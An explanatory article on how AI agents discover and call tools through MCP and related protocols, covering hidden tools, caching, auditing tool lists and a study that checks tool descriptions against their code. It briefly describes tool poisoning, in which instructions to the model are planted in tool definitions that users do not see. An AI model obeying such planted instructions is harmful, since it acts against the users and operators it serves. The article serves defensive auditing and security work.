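# How AI agents discover tools, and how to check what a data source says it can do

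## What an agent knows about a tool before calling it

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for instance by searching a database or changing a customer's address. When someone else holds the data, the agent usually gets a list of available actions from the data source itself. Each entry gives the action's name, a short description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The model reads the entries and picks one.

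This makes it easy to connect a new source, because nobody has to retrain or reprogram the model. It also means that everything the agent knows about the source in advance comes from the people who built it. Their descriptions may be out of date or wrong. Some developers may word them to steer the model, and the list may omit actions that the source will still carry out. Anyone who connects an agent to a source therefore has to decide how much of the list to believe and how to check the rest.

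### The path of one call

The model is the language model that chooses what to do. The host is the application that runs the model, connects to sources and passes the model's calls to them, such as a chat assistant or a company's customer-support program. A source is a program that offers data or actions to agents and provides its own descriptions of them. A tool is one action that a source offers and an agent can call by name.

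In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted open standard for connecting hosts to sources, a source is a "server", and the component inside the host that handles the connection to one server is a "client". One host can run several clients (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so a single agent may draw on many sources at once.

Suppose a support employee asks the host whether order 48213 has shipped. The host has already requested the list of tools from the source, and it now sends the model the question together with the tool descriptions. Microsoft's *Understanding OpenAI functions* says that for OpenAI's models, these descriptions go into the system message, the block of instructions that accompanies a conversation. The model finds a tool that fits and returns a structured request containing the tool's name and the order number. Nothing has accessed the order data yet, because the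 model does not run the function itself. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* explains that the application's code runs it and passes the output back.

In MCP, the host sends the source a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The source runs its own code and returns a result, which the host passes to the model. The model then either writes an answer for the employee or picks another tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) divides call failures into protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, and execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. Hosts should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. If the source replies that it needs more information, the host repeats the call with that information attached.

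The model's choice of a tool affects the data only if the host program forwards the call and the source program executes it, and either can refuse. MCP's specification requires sources to implement proper access controls ("MUST") but recommends that a human who can deny calls always be in the loop ("SHOULD").

### What a tool definition contains

A tool definition is the entry that a source publishes for one tool. An invented definition for the order lookup could look like this in MCP:

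```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "title": "Look up an order",
  "description": "Returns one order by its number, with items, address and delivery status.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The order number, for example 48213"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
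}
```

The `name` is the identifier the model uses to call the tool. It should be unique within one source, but two sources may each offer a `search` tool, so a host that connects to both needs a way to tell them apart, such as a prefix. The `title` is an optional label for people. A host that displays its tools in a menu shows the title, or the name if there is no title.

The `description` explains what the tool does and, often, when to use it. A comment in the November 2025 version of MCP's schema, reproduced on the Rust documentation site Docs.rs, compares this text to a "hint" to the model. That version requires only the name and the input schema, so a tool definition can be valid without a description.

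The `inputSchema` describes the tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. This tool has one required argument, `order_id`, which must be text. Arguments can also have their own descriptions, as this one does. A definition may include an `outputSchema`, which describes the structure of the result. If it does, the source must return structured results that match the schema, and the host should check that they match, although a matching result can still be false.

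An annotation is a short machine-readable claim about a tool's behaviour. In the example, `readOnlyHint` amounts to a claim that the tool changes nothing. The source supplies its own annotations, and the Model Context Protocol requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

None of these fields contains the program that will run. When the model chooses `get_order`, it has one sentence of description and some information about the order number to go on. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "visibility gap". It treats a tool as a pair, T = (D, C), where D is everything the model can read (name, input schema and description) and C is the code, so the model plans from D without seeing C.

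Their example is a tool that is described as looking up the weather. Its code also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may mean no harm, since a history of queries can support later recommendations, but the tool's definition doesn't reveal these extra steps to the user or the model. Calling the tool may not reveal them either, because the forecast can be correct while they happen out of view.

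MCP has no built-in mechanism for checking a tool's description against its code. Shi and colleagues built an automated checker that flagged mismatches in 9.93% of 19,200 tools. Platforms can set their own rules. For example, OpenAI requires developers who submit plugins for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex to describe each tool's purpose explicitly and accurately. Such a rule gives developers a reason to be careful, but it gives the model no additional information.

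### Where self-description comes from

Programs advertised their abilities to one another long before language models could read the advertisements. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes a message language in which software agents tell a "facilitator", a go-between program, which requests they are willing to handle, and the facilitator matches them with agents that need those services. *The KQML Language* gives the example of a stock-price server that announces itself with an `advertise` message. *Dynamic Service Matchmaking Among Agents in Open Information Environments* (Sycara, Klusch and colleagues, 1999) set out matchmaking as a general procedure in which providers advertise, a middle agent stores the advertisements, a requester asks for a capability, and the middle agent returns the advertisements that match. *Larks* (Sycara, Widoff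 and colleagues, 2002) presented a language for this purpose that described capabilities "at an abstract rather than implementation level", so requesters in these systems also relied on a claim and saw no code. A Larks entry consisted mainly of typed inputs, outputs and logical constraints for a matching program to compare, with an optional slot for plain text. Web service descriptions of the period contained even less; Sycara and colleagues objected that languages such as the Web Interface Definition Language gave a service's inputs and outputs but left out what it did. Plain text became central once language models were reading the descriptions. ChatGPT plugins, announced on 23 March 2023 (Willison, 2023, *23rd March 2023*), came with a manifest file that had one description for people and another for the model. In the sample manifest for a to-do list in OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, the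 description for people was "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for the model was "An app for managing a user's TODOs"; a link led to a technical specification of the service's interface. OpenAI has since deprecated those plugins. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI's current plugin rules are written for MCP tools.

### An invented example: the orders source

In this invented example, a retailer runs a data source named `orders` that has code for eight actions. Its support team uses an agent that connects with a support credential, a digital key that identifies the caller and determines what the caller is allowed to do. The table traces each action from the source's code to the model's input as the agent handles a question about a late parcel.

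| Action | Implemented | Executed | Listed | Allowed | Seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `get_order` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `update_address` | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `refund_order` | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `list_customers` | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| `export_report` | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| `run_query` | yes | yes | no | no | no |
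| `delete_order` | yes | no | no | no | no |

"Implemented" means that the source has working code for the action. "Executed" means that the source carries out the action when it receives a call with the support credential, which it does for seven of the eight actions, all except `delete_order`. "Listed" covers the six tools that the source returns when the host uses that credential to request a list of available tools. "Allowed" covers the four tools on the host's allowlist, which are the only ones the host lets the agent call. "Seen" covers the two tools whose definitions the host gives the model for this task.

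Some of these sets are easier to find out than others. The retailer's support team can read the tool list, and it can look up the allowlist and the model's input in the host, which it controls. To find out what the source will execute, someone has to test it or inspect the code and permissions. Perhaps only the source's developers know the full set of implemented actions.

In the example, each set contains the next, but this may not hold in real systems. A source may list a tool that always fails, or a host may keep a tool's name on its allowlist after the source has removed the tool.

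### Four things people call "hidden"

Developers and security researchers may use "hidden capability" to mean any of several gaps between these sets. These gaps matter for safety because people can review and limit only the actions they know about. The gaps have different causes and need different remedies.

The support credential's tool list omits both `delete_order` and `run_query`. Omitting `delete_order` is harmless, because the Model Context Protocol lets a source list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, and this source also refuses the call if anyone tries it. `run_query` is a hidden tool, meaning that the source will run it for the agent's credential even though the list omits it. A manager who approved the credential after reading the six listed tools never considered `run_query`, which may well be more powerful than any of them. If it accepts commands that change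 the database, it can delete orders too, and refusing `delete_order` protects very little. The allowlist prevents this agent from using `run_query`, but another program with the same credential may have no allowlist.

Undeclared behaviour is something a listed tool does that its description does not mention. If `get_order` also sent the customer's address to an advertising company, every "yes" and "no" in the table would stay the same. The allowlist would not help, because the host allows `get_order` based on its description. The manager who approved a lookup would have unknowingly approved a disclosure of personal data.

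"Hidden" can also refer to text that the user is not shown. The employee may see only the title, "Look up an order", while the model receives the whole definition. This was ordinary practice with ChatGPT plugins. *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, a developer's question on a forum, quotes OpenAI's documentation as placing the plugin's description in a message "invisible to end users". MCP recommends that applications make clear which tools they expose to the model, which is less than showing each full definition. Most of the hidden text is dull, such as notes on the format of an order number, and few employees would want to read it. But hidden text also allows tool poisoning, in which someone places instructions to the model inside a tool definition. If the application doesn't display those instructions, a user who must approve the call can't object to them.

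Finally, the host may not have loaded a tool for the model. `update_address` and `refund_order` are on the allowlist, but the model does not see them while it deals with the late parcel. Hosts leave tools out to keep the model's input short. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, recommends tool search for applications with many functions or large schemas, so that rarely used tools are loaded only when the model needs them. The people who run the host can check their settings to see which tools it leaves out. If they looked only at the model's input during this task, they would find two tools for reading orders and might wrongly conclude that the agent cannot spend the retailer's money. The host could load `refund_order` for the next question, and the source would issue the refund.

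## Finding a source and asking what it can do

Before a host can request a tool list, it needs a web address for the source or a command that starts the source on the user's computer. A person can enter this in the host's settings. The host may also look it up in a registry, read it from a file on the source's website, or get tools from a web page the agent is visiting. In every case, the source's developers write the descriptions of its tools. If anyone else checks them, they mostly check who the developers are, so a source with a verified name can still have an inaccurate tool definition.

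### Manual configuration

An administrator enters an address for a remote source, or a command for a local one, in the host's configuration file. The host runs the command to start a program and exchanges messages with it over the program's standard input and output, an arrangement developers call stdio.

The administrator's own judgement is the only check that they have connected to the right source. An MCP source reports a name and version, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the protocol does not verify them, and hosts should not rely on them for security decisions. The name on the screen therefore can't confirm that the administrator used the right address.

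Most configuration faults are mundane. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) assigned 419 fault labels to bug reports from public MCP projects. Thirty-seven labels concerned the settings a host uses to start or reach a source. The most common cause was a program that the host could not find or launch (ten labels), followed by badly formed addresses (seven). Many of these faults stop the source from starting, so somebody is likely to notice them.

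### The MCP Registry

The MCP Registry is a central catalogue of publicly accessible MCP sources. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* names Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft among its backers. A source's developers publish an entry in a file called `server.json`, which contains the source's name and the information a host needs to install or reach it. Hosts and other catalogues can read the entries through a programming interface. The registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and was still a preview in July 2026, with a warning that data resets might occur.

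The registry checks that publishers control the names they register. According to *MCP Registry*, from the unofficial guide modelcontextprotocol.info, a developer who wants a name beginning with `io.github.` followed by a GitHub username has to authenticate through GitHub. A company that wants the name `com.example/orders` has to show that it controls the domain example.com, either through the domain name system (DNS) or over HTTP. For packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* also requires the `mcpName` field inside the package to match the name in `server.json`. This makes it harder to register someone else's package as one's own.

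These checks connect a name to an account, a domain or a package. They don't establish whether `refund_order` refunds an order, or whether example.com belongs to the company the user has in mind. Moderation comes after publication. When the preview opened, Model Context Protocol (2025) invited people to report entries that contained spam or malicious code or that impersonated a legitimate service, which the maintainers could remove. A harmful source may remain in the registry under a verified name until someone reports it.

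### Descriptions at a fixed web address

A website can also publish a description at an address that programs know to try, usually under the path `/.well-known/`. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and later transferred to the Linux Foundation, uses this method for its Agent Cards. An Agent Card is a file in which an agent's developers give its name, address, accepted login methods and "skills", with a description of each skill in ordinary language. A skill is a kind of task the agent takes on, so it is usually broader than a tool.

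A program that fetches the card over a secure connection knows which domain supplied it. The developers can also sign the card cryptographically. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. It isn't evidence that the agent has the skills listed on the card, or that it does nothing beyond them.

MCP server cards are a newer proposal for the same purpose. A server card gives a source's identity, its addresses and the protocol versions it supports. *MCP Server Cards* (Tiwari, 2026) points out that the card omits the tools by design, and a host still has to request them from the source. The omission makes sense because a single public file could not reflect what each caller's credential permits, but it means a reviewer can't use the card to check whether a tool list is complete.

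The status of server cards is unclear. In June 2026, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)* described them as experimental and gave `/.well-known/mcp/server-card` as the typical location. Tiwari found the proposal still open on 7 September. However, according to Lumar's *MCP server card*, a software vendor's documentation page, server cards became a final extension to MCP on 6 October 2026. The page also gives a different reserved location, `/server-card` after the source's MCP address, and lists `/.well-known/` as permitted but not recommended. A vendor's page is weak evidence for such a recent change, so host developers should look for confirmation from the protocol's maintainers before relying on either location.

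Even with a final format, hosts would still need to know which websites to try. In March 2026, Serra (2026) noted in *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism* that agents had no standard way to discover which web domains run an MCP source, and proposed one. The proposal was an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit, and that version was due to expire on 25 September 2026.

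### Tools that a web page registers

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent visiting it in a browser. The page's script registers each tool by calling `document.modelContext.registerTool`, so the site's developers write the tool definitions and nobody has to configure an address. In mid-2026 Search Engine Journal reported that WebMCP was in an origin trial in Chrome, a public test that sites can join before a feature's general release. The specification was still changing, and most websites had not offered any tools.

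The browser knows which website it has loaded, so it can attribute a tool to a site with some confidence. The site's developers can use a setting called `exposedTo` to restrict a tool to particular web origins, which are how the browser distinguishes sites. This helps the website control who uses its tools, but the agent's user learns nothing from it about what the tools do. Chrome also limits a tool description to 500 characters, which is easy to enforce, but the browser has no simple way to check whether the description is true. Chrome's guidance warns of tool poisoning, and an agent that follows a link may encounter it on a site that nobody at the user's company has reviewed.

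### The first request

Once a host can reach a source, the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 sets out the messages they exchange. They use JSON-RPC, a standard format in which each request has a method name and an identifier, and the reply repeats the identifier. The host may begin with `server/discover`. For the `orders` source, the request could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
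  "method": "server/discover",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "support-desk", "version": "3.2" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

The source replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "supportedVersions": ["2026-07-28"],
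    "capabilities": { "tools": { "listChanged": true } },
    "instructions": "Look up orders by number where possible.",
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": { "name": "orders", "version": "5.1" }
    },
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

`supportedVersions` lists the protocol versions the host should choose from. `capabilities` shows that the source offers tools and can notify the host when its list changes, but it doesn't name the tools. `serverInfo` gives the source's name and version, which are unverified.

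The optional `instructions` field contains guidance for the model on using the source. The source's developers write this text, as they do the tool descriptions, and it may reach the model even though it isn't part of any tool definition. A reviewer who reads only the six tool definitions from `orders` would miss it.

Every source must support `server/discover`, but a host can skip it and request the tool list or call a tool straight away. If the source doesn't support the host's protocol version, it returns an error and the host can try another version. The discovery request is most useful to a host that works with both old and new local sources, because the reply shows which kind the host has started.

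### Requesting the tool list

The host requests the tool list with `tools/list`. When it connects to `orders` over HTTP, it sends the support credential in a header alongside the message. The remaining examples leave out most of the `_meta` block, though real requests must include it.

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/list", "params": {} }
```

A source may divide a long list into pages. Six tools hardly need it, but suppose `orders` returns two at a time:

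```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "search_orders",
        "description": "Finds orders by customer name, date or status.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["query"]
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "get_order",
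        "description": "Returns one order by its number, with items, address and delivery status.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["order_id"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "nextCursor": "page-2",
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

`nextCursor` marks where the next page of tools starts. The host sends `tools/list` again with `"cursor": "page-2"` to get `update_address` and `refund_order`, then once more with the next cursor to get `list_customers` and `export_report`. The last page has no `nextCursor`. A host or reviewer that stops after the first page gets only the two tools for reading orders and misses the other four, including the one that issues refunds.

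Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) treats each page of a tool list as a separate response with its own expiry time and does not guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. If the developers of `orders` add or remove a tool between two requests, the host may receive one tool twice or miss another. A host that needs a consistent copy should start again from the first page. If the source rejects a bookmark that used to work, the host should discard every page and start again.

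### Storing the list and hearing about changes

A host doesn't have to request the list for every question. `ttlMs` is the time in milliseconds for which the host may treat a response as fresh. If `t_received` is the moment at which the response arrived, it is fresh while

```
now < t_received + ttlMs
```

With a value of 300,000, a page that arrives at 10:00 is fresh until 10:05. After that, the host should request the page again when it next needs it. The value is only a hint. If the source changes its tools at 10:01, a host using the stored list may not discover the change until it requests the page again.

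`cacheScope` determines who may share a stored response. If it is "public", a shared gateway, which is a program that handles traffic for many users, may store one caller's response and return it to another. "Private" restricts the response to callers with the same authorization. The `orders` list must be private because its tools depend on the caller's credential. If its developers marked it public by mistake, a gateway could give the support agent a manager's list that includes `delete_order`. The source should still refuse the agent's call to that tool, since the specification says not to rely on `cacheScope` for access control. The official Python software development kit (SDK), a library for building sources and hosts, avoids this mistake by default. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* lists the SDK's defaults as private and a `ttlMs` of 0, which makes the response stale as soon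 as it arrives.

A host can also ask the source to notify it of changes:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
  "method": "subscriptions/listen",
  "params": { "notifications": { "toolsListChanged": true } }
}
```

This request opens a stream that stays open. The source must first acknowledge which kinds of notification it will send, and the Model Context Protocol advises hosts to compare this with what they requested. Later, if the tools change, the source should send:

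```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed",
  "params": { "_meta": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/subscriptionId": 5 } }
}
```

The notification doesn't include the tools or describe what changed. It immediately makes the stored list stale, so the host has to send `tools/list` again and compare the new list with the old one itself. Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes* explains that under the new protocol version, a host that never opens a stream receives no change notifications. It depends instead on `ttlMs` and its own decisions about when to check.

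### Calling a tool

To look up the late parcel, the host sends this request over HTTP:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Name: get_order
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":6,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"get_order","arguments":{"order_id":"48213"}}}
```

The tool's name appears in both the message and the `Mcp-Name` header, so a company's gateway can block `refund_order` without reading the message. A caller could easily evade this block if the two names could differ. According to the Model Context Protocol, sources therefore reject requests whose headers don't match the message.

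The source runs its code and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 6,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Order 48213 shipped on 2 October." }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Models sometimes invent tool names. If the model asks for `cancel_order`, which `orders` does not have, and the host forwards the call, the source returns an error:

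```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "error": { "code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: cancel_order" }
}
```

The code -32602 is JSON-RPC's general code for invalid parameters, and MCP also uses it for a missing resource, so the code alone does not identify an unknown tool. The error message is more specific, but it also comes from the source. The message is reasonable evidence that this call failed, but weaker evidence that no such action exists for any caller.

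### What the July 2026 revision changed

Before this revision, a host had to begin with an `initialize` exchange, in which the two sides agreed on the protocol version and their capabilities. Over HTTP, the source could then issue a session identifier, which the host repeated on every later request so that its messages reached the same running copy of the source. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the revision removed both the exchange and the identifier. Each request now carries the information the two sides used to exchange at the start, and any copy of the source can answer it.

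Sessions caused trouble mainly because hosts used them differently. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed them, reported that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open for as long as the program ran. A source's developers couldn't predict which behavior they would get, so a shopping cart stored in the session might vanish before the next call or carry over into an unrelated conversation.

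A session could also change the tool list. Alexander gives the example of a database source that at first lists only one tool, `connect_database`. After the agent calls it, two more tools, `query` and `list_tables`, appear in the list. A manager who read the list at the start would have approved only one of the three tools the agent ended up with. Under the new rules, the source must list all three from the beginning. `connect_database` returns an identifier for the connection, and the other two tools require it as an argument.

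Speed was another motive. When any list might depend on the session, a host had to request every list again for each helper agent it started. Twenty helpers using five sources would need 100 requests. If the helpers share a credential and the lists no longer depend on sessions, five requests are enough.

The change probably affected few sources. Alexander reported a survey in which a language model classified 1,000 randomly chosen open-source repositories. In 90.0% of them, the application code did not refer to the session identifier, and only 2.5% used it to store application data. The survey didn't cover closed commercial sources, which may differ.

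Model Context Protocol (2026) released the specification with updated SDKs for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a rollout across Claude products the same day. Sources that depend on sessions can stay on the earlier version until their developers rewrite them, so a host may have to work with both versions.

### What an auditor can compare

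Under the new Model Context Protocol specification, a source may return different tools to callers with different authorization, and it may change its tools over time. It must not vary the list between connections or as a side effect of other requests. It should also keep the tools in the same order while the set is unchanged, which makes two copies of the list easier to compare.

If an auditor opens two connections to `orders` with the same support credential and requests the complete list of tools on each, the lists should be identical. If they differ, the developers may have changed the tools between the two requests, so the auditor should repeat both. If each connection keeps returning the same list over several repetitions, and the two lists still differ, this suggests that the source is breaking the rule. Before concluding this, the auditor should rule out a gradual update, during which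 some copies of the source may run the new version while others run the old one, and the two connections may reach different copies.

The auditor can also request the list, call `get_order` and request the list again. If `export_report` appears only after the call in repeated trials, the source is probably changing its list as a side effect. If the list includes `delete_order` for a manager's credential but not for the support credential, the source is still following the rule, and the retailer learns something about what each credential permits.

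These comparisons only work if the auditor obtains fresh and complete lists, because a stored copy could hide a change and a missing page could be mistaken for one. The auditor should also send the same client name and version as the retailer's real host. Under the specification, hosts should identify themselves on every request, so a badly behaved source could recognize a well-known auditing program and show it a tidier list than it shows others. The rule about connections doesn't explicitly cover this case.

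An earlier version of the protocol allowed lists to change during a connection, so a difference between lists from an older source need not be a violation. Nothing in the protocol forces a source to follow the new version's rule. Two identical lists show that the source was consistent in those two requests, but the lists may still be incomplete, since `orders` would leave the hidden tool `run_query` out of both.

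### Two tools with the same name

Nobody coordinates tool names between sources. Suppose the retailer also connects its agent to a courier company, whose source has its own `get_order` tool for delivery orders. If the host stores tools under their bare names, one definition may overwrite the other. The host might then send the retailer's order number to the courier, or refuse a call it should allow. An allowlist that contains only the name `get_order` permits both tools, even though the administrator may have reviewed only one.

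Using the prefixes the specification suggests, the host could show the model `orders.get_order` and `courier.get_order`, and remove the prefix before sending the call. The host should not take the prefix from the name in `serverInfo`, because two sources can report the same name. A label that the retailer's administrator assigns is a safer prefix.

The host has to keep the prefixed tool name within the recommended form, which is at most 128 characters long and contains only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. A registry name such as `com.example/orders` would need a small change because it contains a slash. Names should also be case-sensitive, since a source may offer `get_order` and `Get_Order` as separate tools, and a host that ignores case could confuse them.

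### Tools that exist but never reach the host

A tool may be missing from the list because of an ordinary programming mistake. Taraghi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in public repositories that used MCP's Python SDK. They started with 13,555 repositories and kept 279 after removing unpopular and unsuitable ones. Those projects had 3,282 usable bug reports, including 407 about MCP itself. The researchers read those 407 reports and assigned one or more labels to each fault they could identify.

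Nineteen of the 419 labels, or about 4.5%, concerned tools that existed in the code but did not reach the host in a usable form. In 16 cases, the source had registered the tool incorrectly, for instance with a faulty name or input schema, or at the wrong moment during startup. In the other three, the source had registered the tool properly, but the host did not show it. This can happen, for example, when the source fails to declare a capability or the host filters the tool out.

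The researchers also surveyed people who work with MCP and received 41 valid responses. About 27% had encountered a discovery or registration fault, compared with 67% for problems with tool responses. When asked how serious discovery and registration faults were, about 32% chose "critical", the highest proportion for any type of fault, while 58% chose "minor". With so few respondents, the ranking could easily change. The wide spread in ratings is still plausible, because the whole task may depend on a missing tool or may not need it at all.

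The 19 cases may understate how often tools go missing. The study counted only faults that someone had reported and closed, and users are unlikely to report a missing tool they never knew about. The figures come from fairly popular Python projects, so they may not apply to private sources or other programming languages.

To find where a tool was lost, a developer can compare the source's code with its raw reply to `tools/list`, and that reply with what the host displays. If the tool is missing from the reply, the fault is probably in the source. If it is in the reply but missing from the host, the host may have dropped it, which the specification sometimes requires. For example, a developer can mark a tool's argument with `x-mcp-header` to have the host copy it into an HTTP header. If the marker is malformed, a host that connects over HTTP must exclude the whole tool and should log a warning,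 while a host that connects over stdio may ignore the marker. A source can therefore show six tools when a developer tests it on a laptop over stdio and five after the company puts it online over HTTP.

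## Checking a description against what the tool does

A complete tool list can still contain false descriptions. If the source's code is available, someone can compare what each tool's code does with the definition the model receives. Shi and colleagues at Fudan University defined what counts as a mismatch and built a checker that automates this comparison. It flagged about a tenth of 19,200 tools. If the code is closed, a tester has to run the tool and watch what happens.

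### When a description is inconsistent

The Fudan definition separates a tool's function from its side effects. Φ (phi) stands for what the tool does for the caller. Ψ (psi) stands for what running it does to its surroundings, such as writing a file or sending data elsewhere. "Claim" marks the version in the tool definition and "act" the version in the code. A tool is inconsistent if

```
(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act)  or  (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
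```

A tool fails the check if its actual function differs from the claimed one, or if it has at least one effect that its definition does not disclose. It fails the first test if it does either more or less than its description offers. A description that warns of an effect that never happens still passes the second test, because it hides nothing.

Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes, which they illustrate with variations on a file-search tool:

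| Subtype | Concerns | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Function | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed functionality | Function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
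| Resource overconsumption | Side effect | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk before searching |
| State mutation | Side effect | "Search local files by name" | Changes the folder's permissions before searching |
| Data leakage | Side effect | "Search local files by name" | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

Some tools that count as inconsistent have vague or incomplete descriptions rather than false ones. For example, "Process local files" isn't false for a tool that searches files, but it is ambiguous because the model can't tell from it whether the tool reads files or deletes them. Whether a tool counts as overconsuming resources depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

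Suppose the `orders` source describes its `export_report` tool as "Exports orders for a date range as a spreadsheet", but the tool's code creates the spreadsheet and also sends a copy to an address outside the company. The tool passes the first test because its function matches the description. However, the claimed effects leave out the outside transfer, which is one of the actual effects, so the tool fails the second test. Because orders contain customers' names and addresses, the transfer is data leakage.

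If the developers added "and sends a copy to our analytics partner" to the description, the tool would be consistent, but the addresses would still leave the company. Consistency only means that a manager who reads the description knows what they are approving. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of file access by MCP sources, also treats agreement between description and code as a separate question from authorization.

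### How the Fudan checker works

The checker reads a source's code without running it. It looks for the four usual ways Python developers register a tool and recovers the name, input schema and description that the model would receive. In one of the four, MCP's Python SDK takes the description from the docstring, a comment at the top of a function.

Next, it collects the code behind the tool. It starts with the function that the tool runs and follows calls to other functions in the same project, to a depth of three. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, file deletions and reads of stored credentials, with their arguments where it can determine them. For `export_report`, the list would include the network request, along with the outside address if the developers wrote that address into the code.

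Three layers are usually enough to cover a project's own code. About 85% of the 9,975 tools the team counted needed only one or two. At the third layer, only 4.7% of the remaining calls led to further functions in the project, while another 43.3% went to outside libraries. The checker does not follow code into those libraries, so it relies on the list of sensitive operations to detect what they do.

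The checker then gives the description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks two opposite questions. The direct question is whether the description and code are consistent, and the reverse question is whether they are inconsistent. Each answer includes a label and a reason. If the labels agree, including the subtype, the checker accepts them. Otherwise, it sends both reasons to the model in a third request and asks whether the alleged mismatch exists and is more than a trivial detail.

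The wording of the question made a large difference. On 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the direct question alone found only 47.21% of the inconsistent ones. The reverse question found all of them, but 21.2% of the tools it flagged were consistent. The full procedure needed a ruling for 153 of the 400 tools. It found 97.46% of the inconsistent tools (its recall), and 96.00% of the tools it flagged were inconsistent (its precision).

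### How common the mismatches were

Shi and colleagues ran the checker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python sources, taken from a dataset other researchers had compiled from several MCP marketplaces. The checker could compare the description with the code for 17,030 of the tools and found inconsistencies in 1,907, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those it audited. The second figure is more useful because a tool with no description can't be checked.

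The other 2,170 tools, or 11.30%, had no description. The researchers suggest that some developers leave out the docstring because they don't realize that the SDK uses it. The model then has to guess what the tool does from its name and inputs.

Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.40% of the inconsistent tools. Many descriptions seem to cover features that the developers had planned but not built. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of those audited. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers assigned each tool to one main subtype, and a tool with a mismatched function may also have undeclared effects.

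775 sources (35.00%) had at least one inconsistent tool, but the 183 sources with three or more accounted for 60.30% of all cases. Within a source that had several, about two-thirds of the inconsistent tools shared that source's most common subtype of inconsistency, perhaps because the same developers wrote them from the same template. A reviewer who finds that `export_report` sends data out should therefore check the source's other tools for the same fault before looking for new kinds.

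### How many the checker missed

The reported recall of 97.46% is too high as an estimate for the whole collection because the researchers sampled 200 tools that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had cleared. They found eight false positives among the flagged tools and five misses among the cleared ones, so the checker caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample.

But cleared tools were half of the sample and almost 89% of the audited collection. Every miss is by definition a cleared tool, so the sample gives misses too little weight. Scaling both groups to their real sizes corrects this:

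```
cleared tools       17,030 − 1,907          = 15,123
missed mismatches   15,123 × 5/200          ≈    378
correct flags        1,907 × 192/200        ≈  1,831
recall               1,831 / (1,831 + 378)  ≈    83%
```

This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only five misses. The exact 95% confidence interval for five in 200 is about 0.8% to 5.7%, or between 124 and 868 missed tools, which gives a recall between 94% and 68%. These figures depend on the 96% precision and the researchers' own labels being correct. The central estimate is that about 13% of the audited tools were inconsistent, rather than 11.20%.

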